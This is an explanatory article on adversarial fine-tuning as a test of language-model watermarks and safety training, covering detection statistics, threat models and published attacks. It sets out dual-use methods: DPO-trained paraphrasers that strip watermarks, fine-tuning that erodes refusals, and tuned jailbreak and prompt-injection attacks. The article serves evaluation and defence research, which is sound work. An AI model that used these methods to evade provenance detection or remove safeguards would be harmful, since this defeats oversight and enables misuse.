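# Adversarial fine-tuning as a test of watermarks and safeguards in language models

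## Watermarks, safety training and fine-tuning explained

Adversarial fine-tuning means training a language model further so that it defeats a protection, either its own or another model's. Researchers do this to test how well the protection works. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a developer places in generated text so that a detector with a secret key can recognise the text later. Safeguards are any measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as guidance on making a weapon. Both work by changing the probabilities of what a model writes. Further training can change those probabilities again, so fine-tuning is an obvious way to test them.

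### How a watermark gets into text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a page by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost never be "sugary". Most readers won't care which of the two likely words they get, and a watermark uses this freedom to choose between them.

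*A Watermark for Large Language Models* describes the green list, the easiest scheme to follow. Before drawing each token, the software feeds the secret key and the previous token into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token and draws as usual. Because the lists change from token to token, the scheme favours no particular word across the text, and readers don't notice the watermark.

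Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e^δ. With δ = 2 that factor is about 7.4, so if green tokens had half of the probability before, they now have about 88%. But if a single red token had 99.9%, it still has more than 99%, and the watermark leaves almost no trace. This happens in stock phrases (the paper's example is "the quick brown fox") and in much computer code, where the earlier tokens largely determine the next one.

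To detect the watermark, one needs the key and the text but not the model. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and runs a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the text came about without the key. In that case each token is green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary. A text of T tokens should then contain about γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the actual count is G, the z-score measures how far G lies above expectation:

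z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or roughly 7. If the detector finds 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2, a score that about one in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would reach. A detector with a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts, uses a threshold of z ≈ 2.33, or 117 green tokens, so it would flag this text.

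Now somebody rewrites the text, and the new version, also 200 tokens long, has 108 green tokens. The z-score drops to about 1.1. Roughly one unwatermarked text in eight scores that high, so the detector doesn't flag the rewrite. Some of the watermark may well have survived, since 108 is above the average for human writing, but 200 tokens are too few to tell.

A fairly small amount of rewriting can bring a text near the bar, because the list at each position depends on the token before it. Changing one token therefore breaks the link to the key at two positions, its own and the next. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75 × 0.75 of the positions, or about 56%, keep that link. The expected count falls from 130 to about 117, which is right at the bar, so the detector catches about half of such texts.

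*A Watermark for Large Language Models* also analyzes a strict version of the scheme that picks only green tokens, with more encouraging results. In this version, 16 tokens are enough to reach z = 4, a score that unwatermarked text reaches about three times in 100,000. An attacker who alters 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text can turn at most 400 positions red, which leaves 600 green and a z-score of about 6.3. But the strict version would ruin any passage where the only sensible token is red, so a practical scheme has to accept a weaker signal.

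### Watermarks in the random draw

A green list slightly distorts the model's probabilities. Sampling-based watermarks change the source of randomness and leave the probabilities the same, at least on average over keys. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows about pi can check the record afterwards.

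The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came up with the first such scheme in 2022 while working at OpenAI but never published a paper on it, as he recounts in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. The scheme uses the key and the preceding text to compute a number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the sampler combines these numbers with the model's probabilities to favour tokens with a high u. The detector adds up −log(1 − u) over the tokens of a text and checks whether the sum is higher than chance would allow.

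SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, gets a similar effect with a tournament. The sampler draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution, uses the key to assign each a value, and pairs them off. The token with the higher value in each pair advances until one is left. The detector checks whether a text's values are higher overall than they would be in unwatermarked text. Google offers the method as an add-on to the generation step, so the model doesn't need to be retrained.

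In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the context fully determine the next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. OpenAI's textGrain is designed to avoid this. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes it as leaving some randomness in the choice of token, as green lists do, while remaining unbiased like Aaronson's scheme. The key divides the vocabulary into blocks and gives them random scores, and the sampler favours high-scoring blocks. A budget limits how much of the randomness in the model's choices, measured as entropy, the key can use up.

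Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, gave a simplified example in an interview with the Chinese science press (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In it, the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but any single key creates a bias that a detector can pick up.

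Keeping that extra randomness has a drawback, at least in the way textGrain does it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat an edited text of n tokens as a mixture in which some fraction of positions still depends on the key and the rest is noise. In text with plenty of free choices, that fraction has to stay above roughly 1/√n for any detector to work. This matches the intuition from the z-score, where the signal grows with the number of surviving positions and the noise only with √n.

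Watermarks are harder to detect in predictable text, especially with textGrain. Suppose that as text length n grows, the fraction of the watermark that survives editing shrinks like n^(−p) and the model's uncertainty about the next token shrinks like n^(−q). In the basic setting, textGrain is then detectable only if p + q < 1/2, while Aaronson's scheme has the looser condition p + q/2 < 1/2. These limits apply to very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a page of prose. They suggest that editing and predictable subject matter each worsen the other's effect on detection.

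All of this assumes that the developer's stated false positive rate is accurate. The Stanford CRFM's demonstration for *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports a p-value for each text, so flagging everything below 0.01 should give a false positive rate of 1%. But in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text watermarks and three image watermarks and found that the actual rate can be far from the stated one.

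Many guarantees about false positive rates hold only on average over all possible keys, but a provider picks one key and keeps it. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. When Dao and colleagues tested textGrain, which they had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report, the average rate over 1,000 keys stayed near 1%, but some keys had significantly higher rates.

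SynthID's more advanced detector has a different weakness. It sets its threshold using a sample of unwatermarked text, so the threshold is only right for similar text. On Python code, the detector missed the 1% target with every key that Dao and colleagues tried.

The usual measure of an attack on a watermark is the evasion rate, the share of watermarked texts that the detector no longer catches after the attack. This rate means little without the detector's false positive rate, because a detector that flags too much human writing will also look harder to evade.

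### Safeguards, and the training that can undo them

Developers have three main ways to keep dangerous help out of a model's answers. The most common is refusal training, often just called safety training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. This changes how the model responds when asked, but it may still have the relevant knowledge.

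Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as parts of virology, while keeping its performance on other subjects steady. Researchers disagree about whether this erases the knowledge or only makes it hard to reach, and fine-tuning is one of the main ways to find out.

Developers can filter training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject before the model is first trained. If the filter works, the model never learns the material, so an attacker has nothing to recover and would have to teach it from scratch, which takes data and some expertise.

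Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs paired with the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those outputs more probable. This method needs good examples of the desired behaviour, and for some tasks nobody has them.

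Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) avoid this by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices whose product is added to those weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000, less than 1%. LoRA accounts for much of the low cost of attacks on models, and it works with any of the training methods described here.

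Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same input, with one output in each pair marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the new model doesn't drift too far from it. Preference optimisation suits cases where judging an answer is easier than writing an ideal one.

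In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write examples, but the result depends on how well the score measures the desired behaviour. If the score rewards only the absence of a watermark, the model may learn to produce gibberish, since gibberish has no watermark.

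### Two ways to build an adversary

Here, an adversary is a model fine-tuned to defeat a watermark or safeguard in order to test it. It can be a separate model, which leaves the protected model unchanged. A separate model used against a watermark is usually a paraphraser, which rewrites watermarked text while keeping its meaning. One used against safety training writes prompts intended to get a forbidden answer from the protected model. An adaptive adversary is also trained with knowledge of how the protection works, but without the secret key.

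Alternatively, a tester can fine-tune a copy of the protected model to remove the protection. This requires either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service offered by the developer, and attackers differ in what they can access. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and alter its weights. This approach is mostly used on safeguards, because an ordinary text watermark is applied by the sampling software, and a person who runs the weights on their own machine can leave it out. Some watermarks, however, are built into the weights themselves.

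If a paraphraser removes a watermark while keeping the text above a quality threshold, the watermark doesn't survive that amount of rewriting. The threshold is necessary because deleting the text would also remove the watermark. If a copy of a model gives dangerous answers after a little fine-tuning, the safeguard was shallow, but this is weaker evidence of how well the original would resist a user who can only type prompts. A failed attack is harder to interpret in both cases, because a better-trained adversary might have succeeded.

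### Why the tests matter now

In August 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it had a working text watermark and was withholding it. The detector handled light paraphrasing but struggled with translation and with rewriting by another model, and OpenAI called evading it "trivial", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). Two years later OpenAI was adding a watermark to its products, citing European law.

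Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed an accompanying voluntary Code of Practice. The Code accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to provide detection, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) explains.

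A study from the European Commission (2026) explains what the Act's requirements mean for text, and at least two of them involve adversaries. Robustness includes resilience to editing. Reliability includes how hard it is to learn the watermark and forge it by making text that the detector wrongly accepts as watermarked. Forgery could let someone blame a company for text that its model didn't write.

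Anthropic first disclosed its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, on its support pages in August 2026, and explained it in more detail in a post on 14 August. The watermark applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, by early December it covered models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, though the mark may be missing on some older models under unusual sampling settings. Detection was still in private preview for eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

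Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point when a person rewrites the text, but a much weaker one when another language model does, as with a trained paraphraser.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The company said it would add textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks and let API customers anywhere switch it on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Li's reason for such a limit was that, with open access, an attacker could keep revising a text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer found the watermark.

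OpenAI also published detection rates, all at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, as expected where there are few ways to phrase the same idea.

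Editing reduced detection more than subject matter or length did. According to 樊's interview, replacing a tenth of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter lowered it to 17%. The initial 92% is slightly below the 95% for psychology, so the two tests presumably used different texts.

The reported drop in detection from 92% to 17%, after a quarter of the words change, is steeper than expected if each changed word disrupts a green-list watermark at only two positions. In that case, the watermark should still be detectable in about 40% of texts. The reported 17% fits better if each change disrupts three or four positions, which would make sense if the green list at each position depends on several preceding tokens. This calculation is rough and ignores the difference between words and tokens.

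Synonym swaps also require no training or knowledge of textGrain. The 17% seems a sensible upper bound on what would survive an adversary that changes the same number of words but has learned which ones to change.

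## What an adversary knows, can change and can spend

An adversary can train a paraphraser to learn which words to change only if they have some information about the watermark, such as the watermarking method, samples of marked text or the detector's verdicts. Researchers state their assumptions about the adversary in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these assumptions into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a protection works is often either impossible or trivial to falsify.

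### Access to the model and the detector

An attacker's access to the protected model can range from nothing to every parameter:

| Access | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| None (no-box) | The text they want to clean and any public models, but no way to request more samples |
| Queries (black-box) | The model's answers to prompts of their choice |
| Queries with scores | The answers, plus the model's score for every possible next token |
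| Fine-tuning service | A copy that the developer trains on the attacker's data and hosts, often after screening the data |
| Full weights (white-box) | All parameters and internal activations, and the freedom to retrain |

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025) distinguishes online attackers, who can submit texts to the detector and see the results, from offline attackers, who can't. An attacker who has the model's weights could be either, because the weights don't contain an ordinary text watermark's key.

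An adversary who tries to remove a model's safeguards can test the result by sending a harmful request and seeing whether the model refuses, although it may take an expert to tell whether a detailed answer is correct.

An attack that works with little access also works with more, because the attacker can ignore the extra access. Diaa and colleagues therefore test only no-box, offline attackers, since a watermark that fails against them also fails against attackers with more access.

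### Public methods and secret keys

In Diaa and colleagues' terms, an adaptive attacker knows the algorithms that generate keys, embed the watermark and detect it, but not the provider's key. A non-adaptive attacker knows neither the algorithms nor the key. Knowing the algorithms helps even without the provider's key, because the attacker can run the same watermark on a surrogate model with their own keys and practise attacking it.

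Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a stricter definition, in which an attack is adaptive only if it is built after the defence is complete and exploits knowledge of how the defence works. The difference matters because a tester can know a method in full and still run an off-the-shelf attack against it. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers typically evaluate defences for language models with off-the-shelf attacks, if they run optimised attacks at all.

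Security researchers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Methods leak, and developers often publish them anyway, as Google and OpenAI did with their watermarks. A leaked key can be replaced in a moment, without the redesign that a leaked method would require. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also gives avoiding reliance on obscurity as its reason for testing with adaptive attacks.

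Carlini and colleagues argue that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and that nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. A watermark key only partly meets the first condition. The provider can switch to a new key at once, but texts already in circulation carry the old one, so the detector has to check both keys and has two chances to flag human writing by mistake. Some schemes may also fail the second condition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, describe "stealing" attacks that reconstruct parts of a watermarked model's green list from its output.

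Safeguards in an open-weight model have no secret key. Once the weights are public, any attacker can study the safeguards in full, so it makes little sense to test them only against attackers who haven't done so.

### The attack budget

An attack budget is everything the adversary spends, including training examples, training steps, queries, compute, money and the number of settings tried. Diaa and colleagues, for example, report training a paraphraser on 7,000 samples in less than seven GPU hours for under $10.

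These units don't convert easily into one another. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for comparing attacks, tracks queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for FLOPs. A different GPU can change the elapsed time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any easier. With FLOPs, a tester can also add up the computation used by the attacking model, the target and the judge that scores the answers.

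It also matters when the attacker needs the compute. *AdversariaLLM* separates the compute used to find an attack from the compute used to run it. GCG, which searches for a short string to append to a prompt, uses nearly all of its compute on the search. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Best-of-N jailbreaking uses hardly any optimisation but a great many samples. A trained paraphraser is closer to GCG, since it is trained once and then needs very little compute per text. Diaa and colleagues released theirs, so others can use it without paying the $10 to train it.

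The search over settings is the easiest part of an attacker's budget to leave out. Suppose that one in twenty combinations of learning rate, data and training length breaks a safeguard. One random try then has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 40 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) runs 40 such trials for each pair of model and attack. A study that describes only the successful run understates the compute an attacker needs. Testing a safeguard against only one setting makes it look stronger than it is.

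For the same reason, nobody can rank two defences if one withstood 500 training steps and the other fell after 5,000, because the first might have fallen after 600. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that the defender commits to a protection before release and the attacker picks the budget afterwards. They therefore plot harmfulness against training length instead of reporting one stopping point. In all 72 of their runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. This is a fairly weak criterion, and some of these models also lost general ability, but a test that stopped early would have missed much of the increase.

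### What a successful or failed attack proves

The reasoning behind all such tests has four steps.

1. Fix a class of adversaries by their access, knowledge and budget. The protection is only as good as its performance against the best of them. If s(a) is the success rate of adversary a, the quantity of interest is V, the maximum of s(a) over the class.
2. A test runs one adversary from the class, a₀, and measures s(a₀).
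3. Since a₀ is a member of the class, s(a₀) can't exceed V.
4. The protection's true robustness, 1 − V, is therefore at most 1 − s(a₀).

If a paraphraser evades detection in 30% of texts, the watermark survives in at most 70% against that class of adversary. Another adversary in that class could reduce the figure to 5%. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists at that budget, at least for the models and texts tested, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one attack that works while a defender has to show that there is none.

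Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks give a lower bound on the worst damage an adversary can do, while certificates, which are proofs about a model's behaviour, give an upper bound. Certificates scale badly to large language models, so safeguards usually have no upper bound. Watermarks do slightly better, because the worst-case guarantee for the strict green list is such a certificate, but that scheme is too crude to use.

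A failed attack is some evidence that a defense works if the tester tried hard. One check, which Zloczower and colleagues take from earlier research, is to double the number of attack iterations. If the success rate goes up, the original attack was too weak to support any conclusion. Athalye and colleagues add that an attack with no limits should always succeed, so one that doesn't is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues warn that this second check works poorly for prompt attacks, because automated attacks often have success rates well below 100% even against undefended models. With fine-tuning, testers can instead run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model and compare the results.

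Most of this comes from work on image classifiers. Around 2018, researchers were trying to protect them from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a wrong label. The standard attack follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels increases the error fastest. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless but left the errors in place. They defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack across many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

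Two years later, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they studied, usually with simpler attacks than the designers had used. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If they are right, running one fine-tuning recipe unchanged against ten watermarks is a weaker test than the word "adaptive" suggests.

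The pattern has since repeated with language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful help) and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks chosen and tuned for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

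Failure of one kind of attack is also weak evidence that other kinds will fail. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known jailbreaking methods, without any fine-tuning, on models defended against harmful fine-tuning. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences were meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, but the models already had much of the relevant knowledge.

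### Claims for a bounded adversary

One objection to this approach is that a strong enough adversary defeats any watermark or safeguard, so the tests can only show that these protections fail. Someone with unlimited data and compute could train a dangerous model from scratch, whatever safeguards existing models have.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves, under two assumptions, that no watermark can resist every attacker, even when attackers' computing power is limited. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed text still answers the prompt as well as the original, and to make small random changes that often preserve this quality and can eventually lead to most other good answers. The attacker repeatedly changes the text, keeping each change only if the quality holds up. A detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of all good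 answers, so this random walk almost certainly ends at an unflagged one. The changes must preserve the text's quality but not its meaning. In the paper's experiments, the attack lowered the average z-score of a green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6, using models that could be much weaker than the one under attack.

The usual reply is to claim less. Zhang and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks, which they rule out, from weak ones that resist a specified set of changes. A weak watermark can still keep AI text out of training data or make cheating more inconvenient. Schwinn and colleagues similarly regard unconstrained attackers as a way to check the test, not as a realistic threat. A bounded claim may be wrong, but an attacker can then disprove it. For a watermark, such a claim might be that, at a false positive rate of 1% on English texts of 400 tokens, offline attackers who know the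 method and use up to 100 GPU hours evade detection in at most a fifth of cases without the text falling below a stated quality.

A limit on the adversary's computing power is justified only if it reflects what the people the protection is meant to stop could use. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues distinguish cryptography, where breaking the system needs more computation than anyone has, from a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day. A hundred GPU hours is a lot for a student with an essay due but very little for an organised group that wants help with a weapon.

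### Three hard cases

An attacker can simply ask a general model to paraphrase the watermarked text. This attack is non-adaptive and uses no model trained for the purpose, but it can still do very well. In Diaa and colleagues' test against Aaronson's watermark, an unmodified Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters evaded detection in 61.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86.1%. Li and colleagues compared plain rewriting by a language model with four more specialised attacks on six watermarks. On ordinary web text, plain rewriting had the highest average success against every watermark when they counted only rewrites of adequate quality, though none of the other attacks used a paraphraser trained against watermarks. Training such a paraphraser helps only if it then beats these figures. The attacker also needs access to a good model that doesn't add its own watermark to the rewrite, as a commercial model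 may now do.

A user can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, which Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering. This user has the full weights and a budget but no hostile goal, and so is not an adversary under Carlini and colleagues' definition. The case is still useful evidence, perhaps more so than a deliberate attack, because it proves that fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any harmful examples. A real attacker could copy the method to get past a fine-tuning service that screens for harmful data.

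A tester who uses the detector to pick the best of many rewrites overstates how often an offline attacker would succeed. Suppose that each rewrite evades detection with probability 60%. If the tries are independent, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. An online attacker can use the detector to find a rewrite that works, but an offline attacker can't tell which of the five evade detection and still has a 60% chance. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting the best one for each image, which is fair when attackers can see what worked. Scoring a watermark this way assumes that attackers have access to the detector. Diaa and colleagues pick the best of many rewrites only to build training data, and they check those rewrites with keys that the attacker generated. Their attacker can't use the provider's key to choose among the paraphraser's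 outputs.

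## Paraphrasing models trained on preferences to remove watermarks

Researchers often test watermarks with DIPPER, a paraphraser that has no information about any watermark. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained it on novels with several English translations, because two translations of the same paragraph say roughly the same thing in different words. They matched up the sentences in each pair of translations, shuffled the sentences of one, and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model to turn the shuffled version into the other translation. They also labelled each of the 6.3 million pairs with how much the wording and order differed, so users can choose how heavily DIPPER rewrites a text.

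Krishna and colleagues ran DIPPER on 300-token texts with a green-list watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught all the original texts from GPT-2 XL, 97.1% after the lightest rewriting and 57.2% after the heaviest they tried. About 94% of the heaviest rewrites kept the meaning, according to an automatic similarity measure.

DIPPER is still a standard test three years later. *DenMark* (2026) and *PASA* (2026) propose new watermarks and test them against it, and *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) calls it widely used. DIPPER is a reasonable stand-in for someone who rewrites text with whatever tool is at hand. But it's a non-adaptive attack, because it rewrites every text the same way, whatever the watermark.

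### Putting the detector into training

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, used a detector's verdicts as training data. Their detectors looked for general signs of machine writing, not for watermarks. For each prompt, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote two continuations and the detector scored how human each one looked. DPO then trained the model towards the higher-scoring one. After less than a day of training, the AUROC of a detector from OpenAI fell from 0.84 to 0.63. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

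This recipe needs the detector's scores for thousands of training texts, which a watermark's provider can refuse to give. Lukas and Diaa (2024) avoided this requirement for image watermarks in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*. Their attacker knows the watermarking method, generates new keys and trains against those. With less than one GPU hour of optimisation, the attack reduced detection accuracy to 6.3% or less for all five watermarks they tested.

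Diaa and colleagues trained paraphrasers to remove watermarks from text. They sorted rewrites using a watermark detector with their own keys, then trained the paraphrasers on the sorted rewrites with DPO.

### Robustness as a formula

Their starting point is a definition of robustness. Let x be a watermarked text and y a paraphraser's rewrite of it. The detector, VERIFY, takes a text, the key τ and the message m that the watermark encodes, which may be no more than "this came from our model". It returns a p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text would match the key at least as well. The watermark survives if the p-value is below a threshold ρ, which sets the false positive rate and is 0.01 in the main experiments. A function Q scores the quality of the rewrite. The watermark is (ε, δ)-robust if

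Pr[VERIFY(y, τ, m) ≥ ρ and Q(x, y) > δ] < ε

Here δ is a quality threshold, unrelated to the constant δ in the green-list scheme. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.8, for example, fewer than 5% of rewrites may both evade detection and score above 0.8 for quality.

The definition in words differs slightly from this formula. It requires a rewrite that stays good to keep the watermark with probability at least 1 − ε, while the formula limits how often a rewrite is both good and undetected. Suppose a paraphraser ruins nine texts in ten, but the tenth is always good and evades detection. The watermark then fails 10% of the time under the formula but 100% of the time under the wording. The wording seems closer to what matters in practice, because attackers can see when a rewrite is bad and ask for another one, though they can't see whether the watermark is gone.

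The training objective turns robustness around and looks for the paraphraser that does the most damage to it:

maximise over θ_P: E[VERIFY(x′, τ′, m′) + Q(x′, x)]

E stands for the average over everything random in the process. The other symbols, including those that stand behind x and τ′, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_P | The paraphraser's weights, the only thing that training changes |
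| γ | A random seed for making a key |
| τ′ | A surrogate key, which the attacker makes from γ with the public method |
| m′ | A randomly chosen message |
| q | A writing prompt |
| θ_S | The surrogate model, which stands in for the provider's |
| x | The text that the surrogate model writes for q with the watermark on |
| x′ | The paraphraser's rewrite of x |

A high p-value is good for the attacker because it means there is little evidence of a watermark. In the earlier example of a 200-token text, the original has a p-value of about 0.00001 and the rewrite about 0.13. A text with no connection to the key is equally likely to get any p-value between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Gibberish would get p-values just as high, so the objective also includes Q.

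Each key favours different words, so averaging over keys stops the paraphraser from learning which words one particular key favours. It instead learns habits that work against nearly any key, including the provider's.

### From rewrites to preference pairs

Diaa and colleagues use this objective's two terms to sort finished texts, then train the paraphraser on the sorted texts. They do this instead of following the objective's gradient, as ordinary training would, because the paraphraser picks discrete words at random and the detector's output may not change smoothly.

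The attacker first picks a watermarking method, makes a new key and has the surrogate model answer a prompt with the watermark on. If the detector can't find the watermark in this answer, the attacker discards it. Otherwise, an untuned paraphraser rewrites the answer 16 times, and the attacker uses the key to run the detector on each rewrite. A rewrite is preferred if its quality reaches the threshold and the detector finds no watermark in it; otherwise it is rejected. Each preferred rewrite goes into the dataset with the original answer and one rejected rewrite. If there aren't enough rejected rewrites, the attacker uses the watermarked original in place of the missing ones.

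An invented triplet might look like this:

| Role | Text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked original | The old lighthouse opened in 1874 to guide fishing boats safely into the harbour. | 0.00002 |
| Rejected rewrite | The old lighthouse opened in 1874 to help fishing boats get safely into the harbour. | 0.003 |
| Preferred rewrite | Since 1874, fishermen have found their way into port by the beam of this lighthouse. | 0.28 |

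Real examples are several hundred tokens long, and the p-values here are meant for passages of that length. The rejected rewrite repeats long stretches of the original. "There is a tower by the sea" would probably evade detection too, but it leaves out the date and the purpose, so the quality check would reject it.

Sorting rewrites with a known key is a strong attack on its own. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a test in which an attacker with access to the real key or detector made eight rewrites of each text and kept the one with the lowest watermark score. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell to zero for a green-list watermark and to 3% for the paper's own scheme. An offline attacker can't do this, but can get some of the benefit by training the paraphraser in advance to write the kind of text that sorting would have selected.

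### What DPO changes in the paraphraser

For each triplet, DPO computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Nicks and colleagues give the formula, which for a single triplet is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

Here x is the watermarked text, y₊ the preferred rewrite and y₋ the rejected one. The paraphraser in training assigns probability π to a rewrite, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the paraphraser has to stick to the frozen copy.

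At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred rewrite and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.41 with β = 0.5. The paraphraser is trained only on thousands of examples of one rewrite of a text being better than another, without access to the key or the p-values.

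If β is too small, the model drifts too far from the original. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model to evade the commercial detector GPTZero with a very low β, GPTZero's AUROC fell to 0.06, but the model's text became nonsense.

Diaa and colleagues class DPO as reinforcement learning, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced it, presents it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The distinction matters in practice here because training uses a fixed set of preference pairs and never computes the objective itself. A rewrite with a p-value of 0.02 counts as much as one with 0.6, and quality only has to meet a threshold.

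Tuning mainly makes the paraphraser copy less. Diaa and colleagues compared a tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to its untuned version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tuned model shared the fewest word sequences of any length with the watermarked text. It also wrote slightly shorter texts, probably because the sorting doesn't penalise brevity.

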